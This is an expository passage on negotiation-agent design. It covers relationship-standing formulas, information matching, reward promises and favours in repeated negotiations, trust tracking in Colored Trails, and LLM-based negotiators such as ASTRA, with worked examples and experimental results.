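New standing = *νN* + (1 − *ν*)*V*

The learning rate *ν* sets how much the latest negotiation counts. The standing is therefore a running average, in which an old gift gradually loses influence.

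The agent also has a target, *T*, for each number. It wants to close a fraction *κ* of the gap between the present standing and the target:

Desired standing = (1 − *κ*)*V* + *κT*

(This *κ* is the pace at which the agent wants the relationship to develop. It has nothing to do with the weight *k* or with the *κ* in the concession formula.) Setting the new standing equal to the desired one and solving for *N* gives the contribution the agent should aim for:

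*N* = ((*ν* − *κ*)/*ν*)*V* + (*κ*/*ν*)*T*

Suppose the buyer's contributions to the supplier stand at 0.4 and the target is 0.8. With *ν* = 0.2 and *κ* = 0.05, the buyer should contribute 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. The new standing is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42, which is 5% of the way from 0.4 to 0.8.

If *κ* is 0, the relationship-preserving choice, the buyer contributes 0.4 and the standing doesn't change. Any *κ* above 0 improves the standing as long as the target is higher. At the largest value the formula allows, *κ* = *ν*, the buyer contributes the full 0.8 straight away.

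A slow pace keeps each contribution small but takes many negotiations. At *κ* = 0.05, the buyer needs 14 negotiations to close half the gap, or more than a year of monthly orders. At *κ* = 0.2 it needs four.

Giving too much at once may also put off the other side. Debenham and Sierra imagine a grocer who has promised 10% off tomatoes. A customer who gets 15% off may be delighted, but one who gets 95% off may be less keen to shop there again. Debenham and Sierra don't say why, but the customer might well suspect that something is wrong with the tomatoes.

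The buyer uses the same method to calculate what it hopes to receive, assuming the supplier wants the relationship to develop at the same pace. The buyer's target balance for the negotiation is the difference between the two contributions.

Sierra and Debenham have the agent reset its relationship targets after every dialogue, based on its likely future needs, the current state of its relationships with all its partners, and which relationships it could realistically achieve. They leave the formula to the designer. A buyer with only one source for an essential part would presumably set a high target for that supplier and a lower one for its stationery supplier.

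### The cost of keeping things as they are

A buyer still has to contribute something to preserve a relationship. In the example, a buyer's standing falls from 0.4 to 0.32 if it contributes nothing. The required contribution also rises with the standing, so a buyer at 0.8 has to contribute 0.8 every time to stay there.

The standing decays between negotiations too. Debenham and Sierra explain the idea with a customer who stops buying from a butcher and becomes less and less sure that the butcher will keep his promises. In LOGIC, each number drifts towards a value *D*, the agent's reputation:

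Standing after decay = *τV* + (1 − *τ*)*D*

If *τ* is 0.95 and the buyer's reputation is 0.1, one period without contact lowers the buyer's standing from 0.4 to 0.385. To get back to 0.4, the buyer has to contribute 0.46 in the next negotiation instead of 0.40. After ten such periods, its standing is about 0.28, and it would have to contribute 0.88. A buyer that deals with the supplier every period can therefore contribute less each time, but its contributions over ten periods total 4.6, compared with 0.88 for a buyer that waits and then catches up.

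Setting *κ* to 0 does not correct for decay. If the buyer calculates its contribution from the decayed standing of 0.385, it preserves only that level, and over many orders its standing slides towards its reputation. Decay also keeps a buyer that is trying to improve its standing below its target. With *κ* = 0.05, a target of 0.8 and one period of decay before each negotiation, its standing levels off at about 0.46. To reach 0.8, a designer has to choose a faster pace or set the target above 0.8.

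Decay can also help an agent with a good reputation recover from a bad deal. If the buyer's reputation were 0.6, a standing of 0.4 would rise to 0.41 after one period without contact.

### Answering information with information

The targets cover a whole negotiation, but the agent must also choose each reply. Debenham and Simoff (2005), in *An agents establishes trust with equitable information revelation*, propose that the agent should reveal about as much information as it has just learned. The other side may walk away if it thinks the agent is not playing fairly, and revealing a comparable amount makes the agent seem fair.

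Debenham, in *Information-Based Agents Model other Agents by Observing their Actions*, sets out the rule in full. Any offer gives something away, so an agent that is in no hurry could simply wait and ask the other side to make an offer. It has a reason to reply if delay is costly, if the other side might leave, or if it wants to build trust. When it replies, it proceeds as follows:

1. It measures how much the last message reduced its uncertainty about which deals the other side would accept.
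2. It looks for acceptable offers that would give the other side about the same amount of information, and sends the one it likes best.
3. If there are none, it sends the acceptable offer that reveals the most. Debenham calls this rather generous.
4. If it has no acceptable offer at all, it does nothing.

In Debenham's example, a buyer and a seller bargain in whole dollars from $1 to $10. The seller has refused $1 and the buyer has refused $10. The seller then asks for $9, which gives the buyer 0.2548 units of information. The buyer should offer $2, which would give the seller about as much information (0.2559 units), rather than $3, which would give 0.5136.

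When price is the only issue, the rule works much like tit-for-tat on concessions, because a one-dollar concession gets a one-dollar concession in return. The rule and tit-for-tat can differ when there are several issues. Suppose the supplier lowers its price and delivery time by equal amounts, so the buyer learns little about the supplier's priorities. If the buyer replies with D, which can reveal the buyer's exact weights, it gives away much more than it has learned.

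An agent can also choose the offer whose acceptance or refusal would teach it most about the other side, as Sierra and Debenham suggest. They also advise the agent to say as little as possible in its opening message, when it knows least about the other side's position.

### Information the agent should keep to itself

An agent can match the amount of information it receives without matching its value. Sierra and Debenham give the example of a negotiator who wins a contract but has to reveal that the company will close its office in Girona. The negotiator can't know how the other side will use this, so Sierra and Debenham argue that an agent should not try to weigh such a disclosure against the deal. It should ask whether the disclosure helps the conversation progress, whether it deepens a relationship the agent wants to deepen, and whether the other side will keep it secret and not use it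 maliciously.

This goes too far for facts such as the buyer's reservation value, where the loss from disclosing them is easy to calculate. An equal exchange of reservation values could hurt the buyer badly if the buyer had a deadline and the supplier had no other customer to lose. A designer would do better to prohibit disclosing such facts and apply the matching rule to the rest.

Secrets also lose their value once everyone knows them, so the agent needs to know who leaks them. In another of Sierra and Debenham's examples, a merchant sells one customer a case of wine at cost and asks for discretion. Moments later a second customer asks for a quote on the same wine and turns down a fair price. The first customer then comes back for another case at cost. Each of these events makes it more likely that the first customer has talked, though none proves it. The agent keeps a running estimate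 of how much it has confided in each partner and how much has leaked. Sierra and Debenham also mention starting a false rumour to see how it spreads, though a partner who discovered the test might trust the agent less.

### Choosing among the buyer's four offers

LOGIC's cautious tactic applies the target balance to every single reply:

Value received in the last message − value given in the reply ≈ stance × target balance

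If the target balance is zero, each reply should be worth as much to the other side as the last message was to the agent. The random stance then has no effect, because it is multiplied by zero.

Suppose the supplier first asked for *p* = *d* = 0.85 and has now come down to 0.8. This gives the buyer 0.05, so under strict balance the buyer should give 0.05 back. The table shows what each offer would give the supplier, compared with the buyer's last offer. It also applies the target formula, assuming that the standing is a running average of the utility the supplier gets from each deal, starting at 0.4 with a learning rate of 0.2.

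| Offer | Buyer's utility | Supplier's utility | Given to the supplier | Standing if the supplier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.360 |
| B: concede on price | 0.70 | 0.243 | 0.043 | 0.369 |
| C: concede on delivery | 0.70 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.407 |
| D: trade | 0.80 | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.413 |

Under strict balance, the buyer selects B, because 0.043 is closest to 0.05. Under the target formula with *κ* = 0, it selects C, which leaves the standing closest to 0.4. With *κ* = 0.05, the buyer wants a standing of 0.42, so it selects D.

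B and C are both bad choices because D is better than either for both the buyer and the supplier. The buyer would give up 0.10 by choosing B to avoid giving the supplier too much, or by choosing C to avoid improving the relationship too much.

The agent can prevent part of this by the order in which it applies its criteria. Sierra and Debenham suggest that an agent that knows its preferences can first collect offers with similar utility for itself, then choose among them by their effect on intimacy. At 0.80 the buyer would have only A and D to choose from. The target formula now selects D at either pace, because A would lower the standing to 0.36. Strict balance would still select A over D, because A gives 0.05 too little and D gives 0.217 too much.

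When the buyer can choose from every possible offer, strict balance looks less wasteful but more selfish. The buyer's best offer among those that give the supplier exactly 0.05 is *p* = 0 and *d* = 0.357, which is worth 0.25 to the supplier and 0.893 to the buyer. It is Pareto-efficient and balances the record, but the buyer keeps nearly all the benefit of the trade. A supplier that could see both utilities might not consider this fair.

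The result also depends on whose scale the agent uses. If the buyer measured each offer by what the buyer gives up rather than by what the supplier gains, the loss would be 0 for A and D and 0.10 for B and C. All four would differ from the supplier's 0.05 by the same amount.

### What strict balance protects against

Like an agent that matches concessions, a strict balancer is hard to exploit because it can lose at most one step. This helps with a new partner, or with a program that tests how much the other side will concede. Small, matched steps also avoid the suspicion that the grocer's discount might raise, and they keep the buyer from revealing its priorities to a supplier that has revealed none of its own.

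Protection against exploitation matters only when giving lowers the giver's utility, though, and offering D doesn't lower the buyer's. If the supplier accepts D and never reciprocates, the buyer still has a deal worth 0.80. The only real risk is that the supplier uses what it has learned about the buyer's weights in the next negotiation.

A better safeguard may be to limit the buyer's losses but not the supplier's gains. After receiving 0.05, the buyer could consider every offer in which it gives up no more than 0.05 and send the one that is best for the supplier. Of the four offers, it would choose D. If it could make any offer, it would go down to 0.75 and propose *p* = 0 and *d* = 0.833, worth 0.583 to the supplier. If the supplier then conceded nothing further, neither would the buyer, so the buyer would keep most of the protection that strict balance provides. The buyer would need a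 reasonable counterpart model to find these offers.

### What strict balance wastes

Strict balance is slow. If each side gives 0.05 at a time, the buyer needs ten steps to raise the supplier's utility from 0.20 to 0.70. A buyer that sends only five or six offers would reach its deadline first. Two balancers can also stall, as two matchers can.

The record can balance even when both sides do badly. Suppose the buyer concedes only on price and the supplier only on delivery, each in steps of 0.1. Each step lowers the offer's value by 0.07 for the side making it and raises it by 0.03 for the other side. After six steps each, they meet at *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.2. Each has given the other 0.18, so the balance is zero, but the deal is worth only 0.38 to each. Each would have got 0.50 by meeting halfway and 0.70 from the best even deal.

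A related weakness of preserving the standing over a whole negotiation is that it keeps a poor relationship poor. If the supplier has averaged 0.25 in past deals, the offer that changes the standing least gives the supplier about 0.25 again. The rule makes most sense when the relationship is already where the agent wants it, or when the agent expects too few future orders to earn back the cost of improving it.

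Sierra and Debenham recognised some of the problem with balancing every reply and described a "less neurotic" tactic, in which the agent aims for the target balance over the whole dialogue. The buyer could then send D at once and see what the supplier does over the next few turns. This allows larger steps and gives the supplier time to respond, but the buyer has to decide how long to wait. If it waits until the end of the dialogue, it can respond to a supplier that gave nothing back only in the next negotiation.

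### What has been tested

The 2007 LOGIC paper and Debenham's 2009 restatement report no experiments. Debenham wrote that work was under way on adding the model to a widely used e-procurement program, whose users had complained that it ignored long-lasting relationships. The complaint suggests that companies wanted software that takes relationships into account, but it is not evidence that LOGIC would do this well. A designer would have to set the learning rate, pace, decay and targets without data.

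*Reducing Mistrust in Agent-Human Negotiations* (2014) describes a related experiment on whether a software agent can reduce mistrust among the people it negotiates with by volunteering information it doesn't have to disclose. Volunteering information is more generous than matching what the other side discloses, so this experiment is more relevant to openness than to balance.

*An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations* bears more directly on whether to balance each reply or balance over a relationship. People negotiated several times with a conversational agent in Colored Trails, a game used to study negotiation. They were more likely to discover Pareto-efficient deals over time if the agent asked for favours. When it asked in the early negotiations, people found more joint value in the later ones, whether or not it ever returned the favours. Evidently,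 people can find good deals even when favours go unpaid. They may not want to deal with such an agent again, though, because one side can feel used even when the pair creates a lot of value together.

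## Using promises and favours when the agents will meet again

If the buyer and the supplier expect to meet again, they can also bargain with next month's terms. The buyer can ask for a good deal now and promise the supplier a better one later, or accept a poor deal now and expect the supplier to make up for it next time.

Taking turns does not always create value. Suppose the buyer got everything it wanted one month (utility 1) and the supplier got everything the next. Each would average 0.50, less than the 0.70 each could get every month from the lowest price and the slowest delivery. If two sides can divide the issues finely and their needs stay the same, they gain nothing by taking turns.

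Taking turns helps when something can't be divided. Mell, Lucas and colleagues, in *Saying YES! The Cross-cultural Complexities of Favors and Trust in Human-Agent Negotiation*, give the example of two roommates who share a necklace. Beth can let Alice wear it tonight and wear it herself another night. Each night's deal favours one of them, but the series suits both. Taking turns also helps when the two sides' needs change from month to month, or when one side is more willing to wait for its share.

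### Promising a limit on the next negotiation

In *Negotiating using rewards* (2007), Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues designed agents that attach promises to their offers. In their example, a car buyer wants a red car but has offered too little for it. The seller asks the buyer to take a blue one at the seller's price, and in return promises at least 10% off next year's servicing. The promise (a "reward") limits what the seller can ask for when they negotiate the servicing price, but doesn't settle that price.

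The protocol adds two messages to alternating offers, one to promise a reward and one to request one. If the other side accepts, both sides are committed to the deal, and the reward is due once they have carried out the deal. A new offer cancels the previous offer and its reward. A program can store these commitments and check every message against them.

An agent works out a reward in four steps:

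1. It measures how far its offer concedes on the issues it cares about more than the other side does, and how far on the issues it cares about less. Each figure runs from 0 (its favourite terms) to 1 (the worst terms in its range).
2. It adds the two figures. If the total is below 1, the agent is taking more than it gives, so it should promise a reward. If the total is above 1, it should ask for one. At exactly 1 it does neither.
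3. It swaps the two figures to get the limits for the next negotiation.
4. It sends a promise only if it can keep it and still reach its target utility for the two negotiations together.

Suppose the buyer proposes *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, worth 0.78 to it. *p* and *d* total 0.6, so it should promise a reward. Swapping the two values, it would promise not to ask for a price below 0.5 or a delivery time below 0.1 next month. If its target for the two months is 1.2, it needs another 0.42 (ignoring any loss from delay). The method applies this minimum to each issue separately, so the buyer can accept values of *p* and *d* up to 0.58. Both promised limits are below that, so the buyer sends the promise. With a target of 1.4, it would need another 0.62 and could not accept a price above 0.38, so it would make the same offer without the promise.

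The promise does not guarantee that the buyer will repay the supplier. Swapping the figures leaves their total at 0.6, so the buyer can still open next month with *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, which is worth 0.62 to the buyer and 0.22 to the supplier. The promise only protects the supplier against an even worse demand. To guarantee repayment, a designer would have to set limits that compensate the supplier for what it gave away.

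### Choosing the offer and the promise together

An agent that receives a promise adds the offer's current value to the value it expects from the next negotiation within the promised limits, discounted for the delay. It accepts if the total is at least as good as the package it was about to send.

An agent could attach rewards to the offers that an ordinary concession rule produces. Because such rules start with ambitious offers, the agent would always begin by promising rewards and could ask for them only later in the negotiation. A patient agent might do better to concede at once and ask for repayment in the next one.

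Ramchurn and colleagues therefore designed a "reward-based tactic" that chooses both parts together. An agent using it compares how much utility it would get from its own last package and from the other side's, then concedes a fixed fraction of the difference. If the buyer values its own last package at 1.40 and the supplier's at 0.80, and the fraction is a tenth, the buyer's next package should be worth 1.34 to it. The buyer then searches for a package of that value that is as attractive as possible to the supplier, much like a trade-off offer spread over two negotiations.

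If the search fails, the tactic falls back on a time-based concession rule. It avoids tit-for-tat because an offer that comes with a promise doesn't show how much the other side has conceded.

### Fewer messages and more agreements

In the experiments, pairs of agents negotiated twice over four issues, two of which mattered more to one agent and two to the other. The second negotiation took place only if the first ended in agreement. The table shows the two agents' combined utility over both negotiations.

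| Agents | Offers per agreement | Success rate | Utility per agreement | Utility including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based tactic | 26 | 100% | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Half reward-based, half ordinary rules with rewards | 56 | 100% | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Ordinary rules with rewards | 58 | 99% | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Ordinary rules without rewards | 547 | 87% | 1.84 | 1.60 |

Ramchurn and colleagues report that the reward-based tactic raised utility by 26% and needed 21 times fewer messages. The 26% is the rise from 1.60 to 2.02, which includes failed negotiations. Utility per agreement rose by only 10%, so more than half of the benefit came from reaching agreement more often. The agents without rewards could also narrow their demands in the second negotiation to meet their targets, but they did so privately, which may have contributed to their failures.

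In the mixed group, agents using either method got about 0.96 each, so trying to please their partners didn't leave the reward-based agents open to exploitation. However, when one agent's target stayed at 0.5 and the other's rose above 0.7, they still reached agreement, but the agent with the higher target gained at its partner's expense. When both targets were high, the agents agreed less often and both lost.

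A promise also loses value if the next negotiation is far away. In another test, the agents used fewer rewards as the gap between negotiations grew, and beyond a certain gap they needed many more offers to agree. So promises that would work well for a supplier that sells to the buyer every month may be of little use to one that sells once a year.

### How two fair negotiators can become hostile

A relationship can also change without any promises, because each side reacts to how the last deal turned out. *A Behavioral Simulation Model of Single and Iterative Negotiations*, by Darling and Richardson, studies this with simulated negotiators. Each starts from its favourite deal on two issues, and they take turns making a small concession on one issue until their offers meet. They choose only which issue to concede on, using a weight on the other side's payoff much like *k*.

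Here the weight can also be negative. At −1, a negotiator counts the other side's gain as its own loss. Darling and Richardson call this "competitive", but it is more hostile than competitive in the sense used so far. Both negotiators begin at 0 and adjust the weight after each deal:

1. **Concern for self.** The negotiator compares its payoff with a reference point. This is the average of what it got in the past, what it would have got by splitting every issue down the middle, and what it thinks the other side got. If its payoff is lower, it reduces *k*. If its payoff is higher, it changes nothing.
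2. **Concern for fairness.** If it thinks it did worse than the other side, it reduces *k*. If it thinks it did better, it raises *k*.

Suppose two negotiators have both averaged 0.80 in the past, but this time there is less to share and each gets 0.60. Splitting the issues would have given each of them 0.50. The reference point is (0.80 + 0.50 + 0.60)/3 = 0.63, so both are dissatisfied, even though the deal is even and better than splitting the issues. Both become more hostile, although neither has treated the other badly. A good deal after several poor ones doesn't reverse this, because a satisfied negotiator doesn't change its weight.

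In the running example, while both weights stay above −1, the buyer concedes on delivery and the supplier on price, and they reach the deal that gives each 0.70. Once both weights fall below −1, each prefers the concession that helps the other least, so the buyer concedes on price and the supplier on delivery. They end up with the highest price and the fastest delivery, worth 0.30 to each. Even after they get used to 0.30, their reference point is (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.30)/3 = 0.37, so they stay dissatisfied and, under these rules, never recover.

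In Darling and Richardson's simulations with a new problem each time, the two weights often moved in opposite directions as first one side and then the other did better, but both drifted slowly towards hostility. In some simulations with a fixed, lopsided problem, the negotiator who was ahead became friendlier and the one who was behind became tougher. This led them to a new deal that was worse for both and still left the same negotiator behind.

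The drift disappeared when the negotiators had a biased view of each other's payoffs. Many people assume that whatever they gain, the other side loses. The simulation modelled this bias by averaging the other side's true payoff with what would be left of a fixed total of 1 after the negotiator's own payoff. If both get 0.70, each thinks the other got (0.70 + 0.30)/2 = 0.50. Each believes it did better than the other, and becomes friendlier out of fairness. But when both get less than half, the same bias makes each think it did worse.

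Darling and Richardson conclude that a program showing people each other's payoffs should guard against envy, and that one improving a deal should avoid raising expectations for the next. A designer of software agents can more simply let *k* rise after a good surprise as well as fall after a bad one. The adjustment rules are assumptions, and Darling and Richardson don't claim that they describe real negotiators accurately. The simulation shows that ordinary reactions can lead to hostility, but not how often they do.

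### Keeping promises to those who keep theirs

Ramchurn and colleagues assume that agents keep their promises, but in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks* (2010), Gal, Grosz and colleagues let players break them. They used Colored Trails, a game in which players need chips of certain colours to cross a board and can trade for the ones they lack. After agreeing to a trade, each player decided how many of the promised chips to send without seeing what the other was sending.

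Their agent kept two scores for its partner. Reliability was the share of promised chips that the partner delivered, and helpfulness was the share of its proposals that offered more chips than they asked for. The agent started out reliable and gave more weight to the partner's result when these scores were high. It sent a highly reliable partner everything it had promised and usually sent an unreliable one nothing. It sometimes sent a partner in between only part of what it owed, for instance slightly too few chips for the partner to finish without the agent.

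The researchers compared 58 games between the agent and a person with 110 results from people playing each other.

| Situation | Agent's average score against people | People's average score against people |
|---|---|---|
| Each player needs the other | 163 | 131 |
| Only the other player needs help | 187 | 181 |
| Only this player needs help | 82 | 102 |
| All games | 143 | 136 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. In those games the agent reached its goal 90% of the time, compared with 67% for people, and its offers were better for both sides than people's. Tracking reliability seems to help most when each side has something the other needs, and so can respond to a broken promise.

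The agent delivered 81% of the value it had promised, while people playing people delivered 49%. It also accepted fewer offers, 38% compared with 53%. Its score was higher in games where it was more reliable, but this doesn't prove that reliability caused the higher scores. The agent was most reliable with reliable partners, who would have raised its score anyway.

In a second experiment, Gal and colleagues put a similar agent into four-player games against other programs, some of which students had written. It kept a separate record for each partner and matched its behaviour to each one. It averaged 170.6 against cooperative programs and 142.5 against uncooperative ones, while the cooperative programs scored 114.8 and the uncooperative ones 98.2. The agent aimed to be only moderately helpful and reliable towards partners that were very helpful and very reliable, so it did not fully reciprocate.

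### Asking for a favour and returning it

A favour is looser than a reward because the agent asking for it doesn't say exactly how it will repay it. In *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch tested favours with 167 people, who each played five rounds of Colored Trails against an agent. In each of the first four rounds, the agent made one offer, which the person accepted or refused.

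| Rounds | If the person refuses | Offer from an agent that returns favours | Offer from an agent that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Person 2, agent 8 | Person 1, agent 32 | Person 1, agent 32 |
| 2 and 4 | Person 8, agent 2 | Person 32, agent 1 | Person 4, agent 8 |

Both the person and the agent end up with 10 points if the person refuses the first two offers, and with 33 if the person accepts and the agent returns the favour. Half the agents asked for the first-round deal as a favour and said they would owe the person one. The others made the same offer in neutral words.

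When the agent returned favours, people who had accepted in the first round were much more likely to accept both offers in rounds 3 and 4 if they had heard the request for a favour. People who had done a favour and got nothing back were less likely to accept in round 3 than the poor offers alone would explain.

In the last round the person made the offer. People who had heard favour language found 2.8 more points of value (25.03 compared with 22.19, out of a possible 32), perhaps because the language made them look for trades. But they kept about 1.8 of those extra points for themselves. The agent's share depended on whether it had made good offers earlier. An agent that asks for favours and never returns them may therefore teach people to find extra value and keep it for themselves.

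In this game, a person who did the agent a favour lost 1 point, and the agent gained 24. Real favours rarely help the receiver so much for so little. A supplier that has to work a weekend to help a buyer loses much more if the buyer never repays the favour, so it may refuse the kind of request that a person in the game could grant at almost no loss.

Mell and colleagues extended the study to people in India and found that an agent earned the most trust by asking for a favour and then returning it. Trust fell if either part was missing. An agent that made equally generous offers without mentioning favours got less credit for them. To benefit fully from a concession, the buyer may have to tell the supplier that it repays an earlier favour.

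Indian participants accepted more offers than Americans did, although they may have been more distrustful of an agent that had betrayed them. The researchers suggest that the Indian participants accepted these offers to avoid a loss. An agent that treats every acceptance as a sign of goodwill could therefore overestimate how strong the relationship is.

### Pleasant agents and points

An agent's tone can affect its results too. Johnathan Mell and Jonathan Gratch built IAGO, a web platform on which people and agents exchange offers, messages and emotional expressions. *Grumpy & Pinocchio* (Mell, 2017) describes an experiment in which 196 people each had ten minutes to divide 20 items with one of four agents. The person and the agent ranked the items in opposite orders, so both could do well by trading.

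| | Reveals its preferences only in return | Reveals its preferences freely |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | Merlin | Pinocchio |
| Nasty | Rumple | Grumpy |

All four followed the same rules for making and accepting offers. A nice agent apologised when it rejected an offer and looked sad when it received a bad one. A nasty agent replied "That's not fair" and looked angry.

The secretive agents produced less value for both sides. More of their negotiations ran out of time, which left each side with only 4 points. People sent the most messages to Rumple, the nasty and secretive agent, so they were not ignoring it. The rule of matching information with information carries a similar risk, since a person who doesn't know the rule may run out of time before giving the agent anything to match.

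Nasty agents scored better relative to their human partners than nice ones did. Pinocchio was the only agent that scored lower than its human partners on average, which suggests a trade-off between being likeable and winning points. The effect should not be exaggerated, because across all four designs the agents won 30 negotiations and lost 26, and most of the rest were ties. Mell compared points, messages and emotional expressions, but not how much people liked each agent. Each person negotiated only once, so nobody had the chance to refuse to deal with Grumpy again.

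Bad treatment may affect how people bargain later. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018), in *Welcome to the Real World*, found that an agent's strategy can make people more willing to deceive. In a further series of studies, Mell, Lucas and colleagues deliberately gave people a particular kind of bad experience with an agent, which predictably changed how far those people endorsed deception. If the supplier's manager decides how the supplier's program should behave, a buyer whose nasty tactics win this month could face a less honest program next month.

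### When no next time is left

Promises and favours depend on the other side having a later chance to respond. In Ramchurn and colleagues' experiments, agents could promise rewards only in the first of two negotiations, because no negotiation followed the second. If both sides know which order will be the last, neither has a selfish reason to repay a favour on it. Knowing this, they also have less reason to do favours on the order before it.

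Uncertainty about when the relationship will end can help sustain promises. Suppose keeping a promise would leave the supplier 0.20 worse off, and each future order from this buyer is worth 0.10 more to it than its next-best use of the time. If there is always an 80% chance of another order, the supplier can expect four more, worth 0.40 in total (ignoring delay), so it should keep its promise. At 50%, it can expect only one more, worth 0.10, so it gains by breaking the promise. The buyer can use the same calculation to decide how large a favour to risk.

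People don't always exploit the last round. The participants in the favour experiment knew there would be five rounds, but in the fifth they still gave more to agents that had treated them well. Caution may partly explain this, because they didn't know the agent would accept any offer. A program that maximises its own utility might exploit the last round.

An agent that judges a partner by its record is slow to notice when the partner stops being reliable. Gal and colleagues point out that a partner may behave reliably at first and then take advantage of the trust it has earned. If an agent averages over all past promises and rates anything above two-thirds as high, a partner that has kept nine equal promises can break the next four and still be rated high. A designer could give recent promises more weight, or limit how much the agent risks at once, whatever the partner's record.

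The other remedy is enforcement. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that a neutral institution could check whether agents keep their commitments, and that an agent without such protection should use a model of trust. An institution can easily enforce a promise such as "no price below 0.5 next month", but it would have more trouble with "I owe you one", because the two sides have never agreed on what would count as repayment.

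## Setting the attitude of a language-model negotiator

The agents described so far get their attitude from a number or rule that a designer writes into the program. A language model also takes instructions in ordinary words, so a designer can tell it to be a cooperative buyer or a ruthless one. The other method is to compute the offer outside the model and use the model to put it into words.

A prompt is easier to write than a program, but it gives the designer less precise control. The word "cooperative" may change how much the buyer first offers, how fast it concedes, which offers it accepts and how politely it writes. A program can set each of these separately, but someone must first define the utilities it uses.

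### How ASTRA computes an offer

*ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that mostly uses the second method. In the negotiation, two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. A package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points to a camper, depending on whether the camper ranks that item first, second or third, so a camper can score at most 36. If either camper walks away, each gets 5 points.

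The agent starts by asking which item matters most to its partner. If the answer is unclear, it assumes that the partner's priorities are the reverse of its own. It then works out each offer in three stages:

1. **Read the partner's last offer.** The offer is fair if the two scores differ by at most 4 points, or if the partner keeps no more than half of its maximum score. The partner's stance is generous if its own score is lower than in its previous offer, greedy if it is higher, and neutral if it is the same.
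2. **Generate candidates.** The language model chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 and a cap on the agent's own score. A linear-programming solver, a standard optimisation tool, then finds the division within that cap that maximises own score + (1 − λ) × partner's score. The agent repeats this with nearby values of λ and lower caps, and keeps the best results.
3. **Rank them.** The model plays the partner and estimates how acceptable each candidate is. It also picks one of nine tactics, four competitive and five collaborative, and ranks the candidates by how well they fit it. Acceptability counts for 35% of the final score and the tactic for 65%.

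In this formula, 1 − λ plays the same role as the weight *k*. At λ = 1 the agent ignores the partner's score, and at λ = 0 it weights both scores equally. The formula never gives the partner more weight than the agent, although the paper describes a λ near 0 as favouring the partner. On average, the model set λ to about 0.9 against greedy partners, 0.5 against neutral ones and 0.3 against generous ones. This is a kind of tit-for-tat in which the agent changes its attitude when the partner's stance changes.

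The cap can matter more than λ. Suppose the agent values food most and the partner values firewood most. A package of firewood is then worth 3 to the agent and 5 to the partner, so the solver gives away all the firewood only if 5(1 − λ) > 3, or λ < 0.4. With a cap of 30, any λ above 0.4 produces the same offer, worth 30 to the agent and 10 to the partner. The average λ values for greedy and neutral partners are both above 0.4.

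### When the model chooses among the solver's offers

In a sample dialogue with these priorities, the partner moved from an offer worth 17 to the agent and 21 to itself to one worth 16 and 20. ASTRA classed this as generous because the partner's own score had fallen, although the agent's had fallen too. It set λ to 0.3 and considered five replies:

| Agent takes | Agent's score | Partner's score | Estimated acceptability | Fit with tactic |
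|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 food, 3 water, 1 firewood | 30 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 food, 3 water | 27 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 food, 2 water, 1 firewood | 26 | 14 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 3 food, 2 water | 23 | 19 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 food, 1 water, 1 firewood | 22 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The agent sent the third offer, although the second was worth one point more to each side. The solver had found the second offer, but the model rated the third as more acceptable and a better fit for its tactic of answering a concession with a concession. A designer could prevent this by checking the candidates before the model ranks them and deleting any that is worse for both sides than another. The mistake did little harm here because the two sides later agreed on the fourth division, which is efficient.

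### Better terms and more walk-aways

Kwon and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each pairing. The table gives the agent's score first and the partner's second.

| Agent | Partner | Scores when they agreed | Walk-aways | Scores over all runs | Sum over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the offer module | Ordinary | 20.75 and 16.83 | 4% | 20.12 and 16.36 | 36.48 |
| With the offer module | Ordinary | 24.31 and 14.50 | 16% | 21.22 and 12.98 | 34.20 |
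| With the offer module | Told to be fair | 25.24 and 13.92 | 35% | 18.16 and 10.80 | 28.96 |
| With the offer module | Told to be greedy | 24.33 and 16.20 | 85% | 7.90 and 6.68 | 14.58 |

Against the ordinary partner, the module raised the agent's score by 3.56 points when they reached agreement, but by only 1.10 over all runs. The partner's score fell by 3.38 over all runs, so the joint score fell from 36.48 to 34.20. This drop came from the extra walk-aways, since the agreements had a slightly higher joint score with the module than without it (38.81 compared with 37.58).

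The agent walks away if its partner concedes nothing for three turns in a row. Against the greedy partner, it would have done better to accept a deal worth 8 points every time. Walking away could still help if the same partner came back and had learned to concede. Kwon and colleagues mention reputation as a reason for the rule, but they did not test repeated negotiations.

A designer who wants to keep the partner can change the weights in the third stage. When the agent ranked candidates only by acceptability, it scored 19.88 and its partner scored 17.25, with 3% walk-aways. With the weights that Kwon and colleagues preferred, the scores in the same test were 23.45 and 11.85, with 11% walk-aways. The collaborative setting, ranking only by acceptability, therefore lowered the agent's score by 3.57 points and raised the partner's by 5.40.

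ASTRA ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o also played most of the partners. It sometimes allocated more packages than there were, or proposed a deal worse for itself than the one it had just been offered. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, so a solver may help them less. Six experts rated ASTRA's moves as more strategic than the ordinary agent's, but nobody has reported how well it negotiates with people.

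### Leaving the price to a formula

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, give the model no say over the price. Their agent buys transport for a freight broker. It uses Faratin and colleagues' deadline curve, but calculates *β* from the gap between the lowest price and the broker's target:

*β* = 3 / gap as a percentage of the lowest price

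The broker concedes early when the gap is 2% (*β* = 1.5), since it has little to gain by holding out, and late when the gap is 6% (*β* = 0.5).

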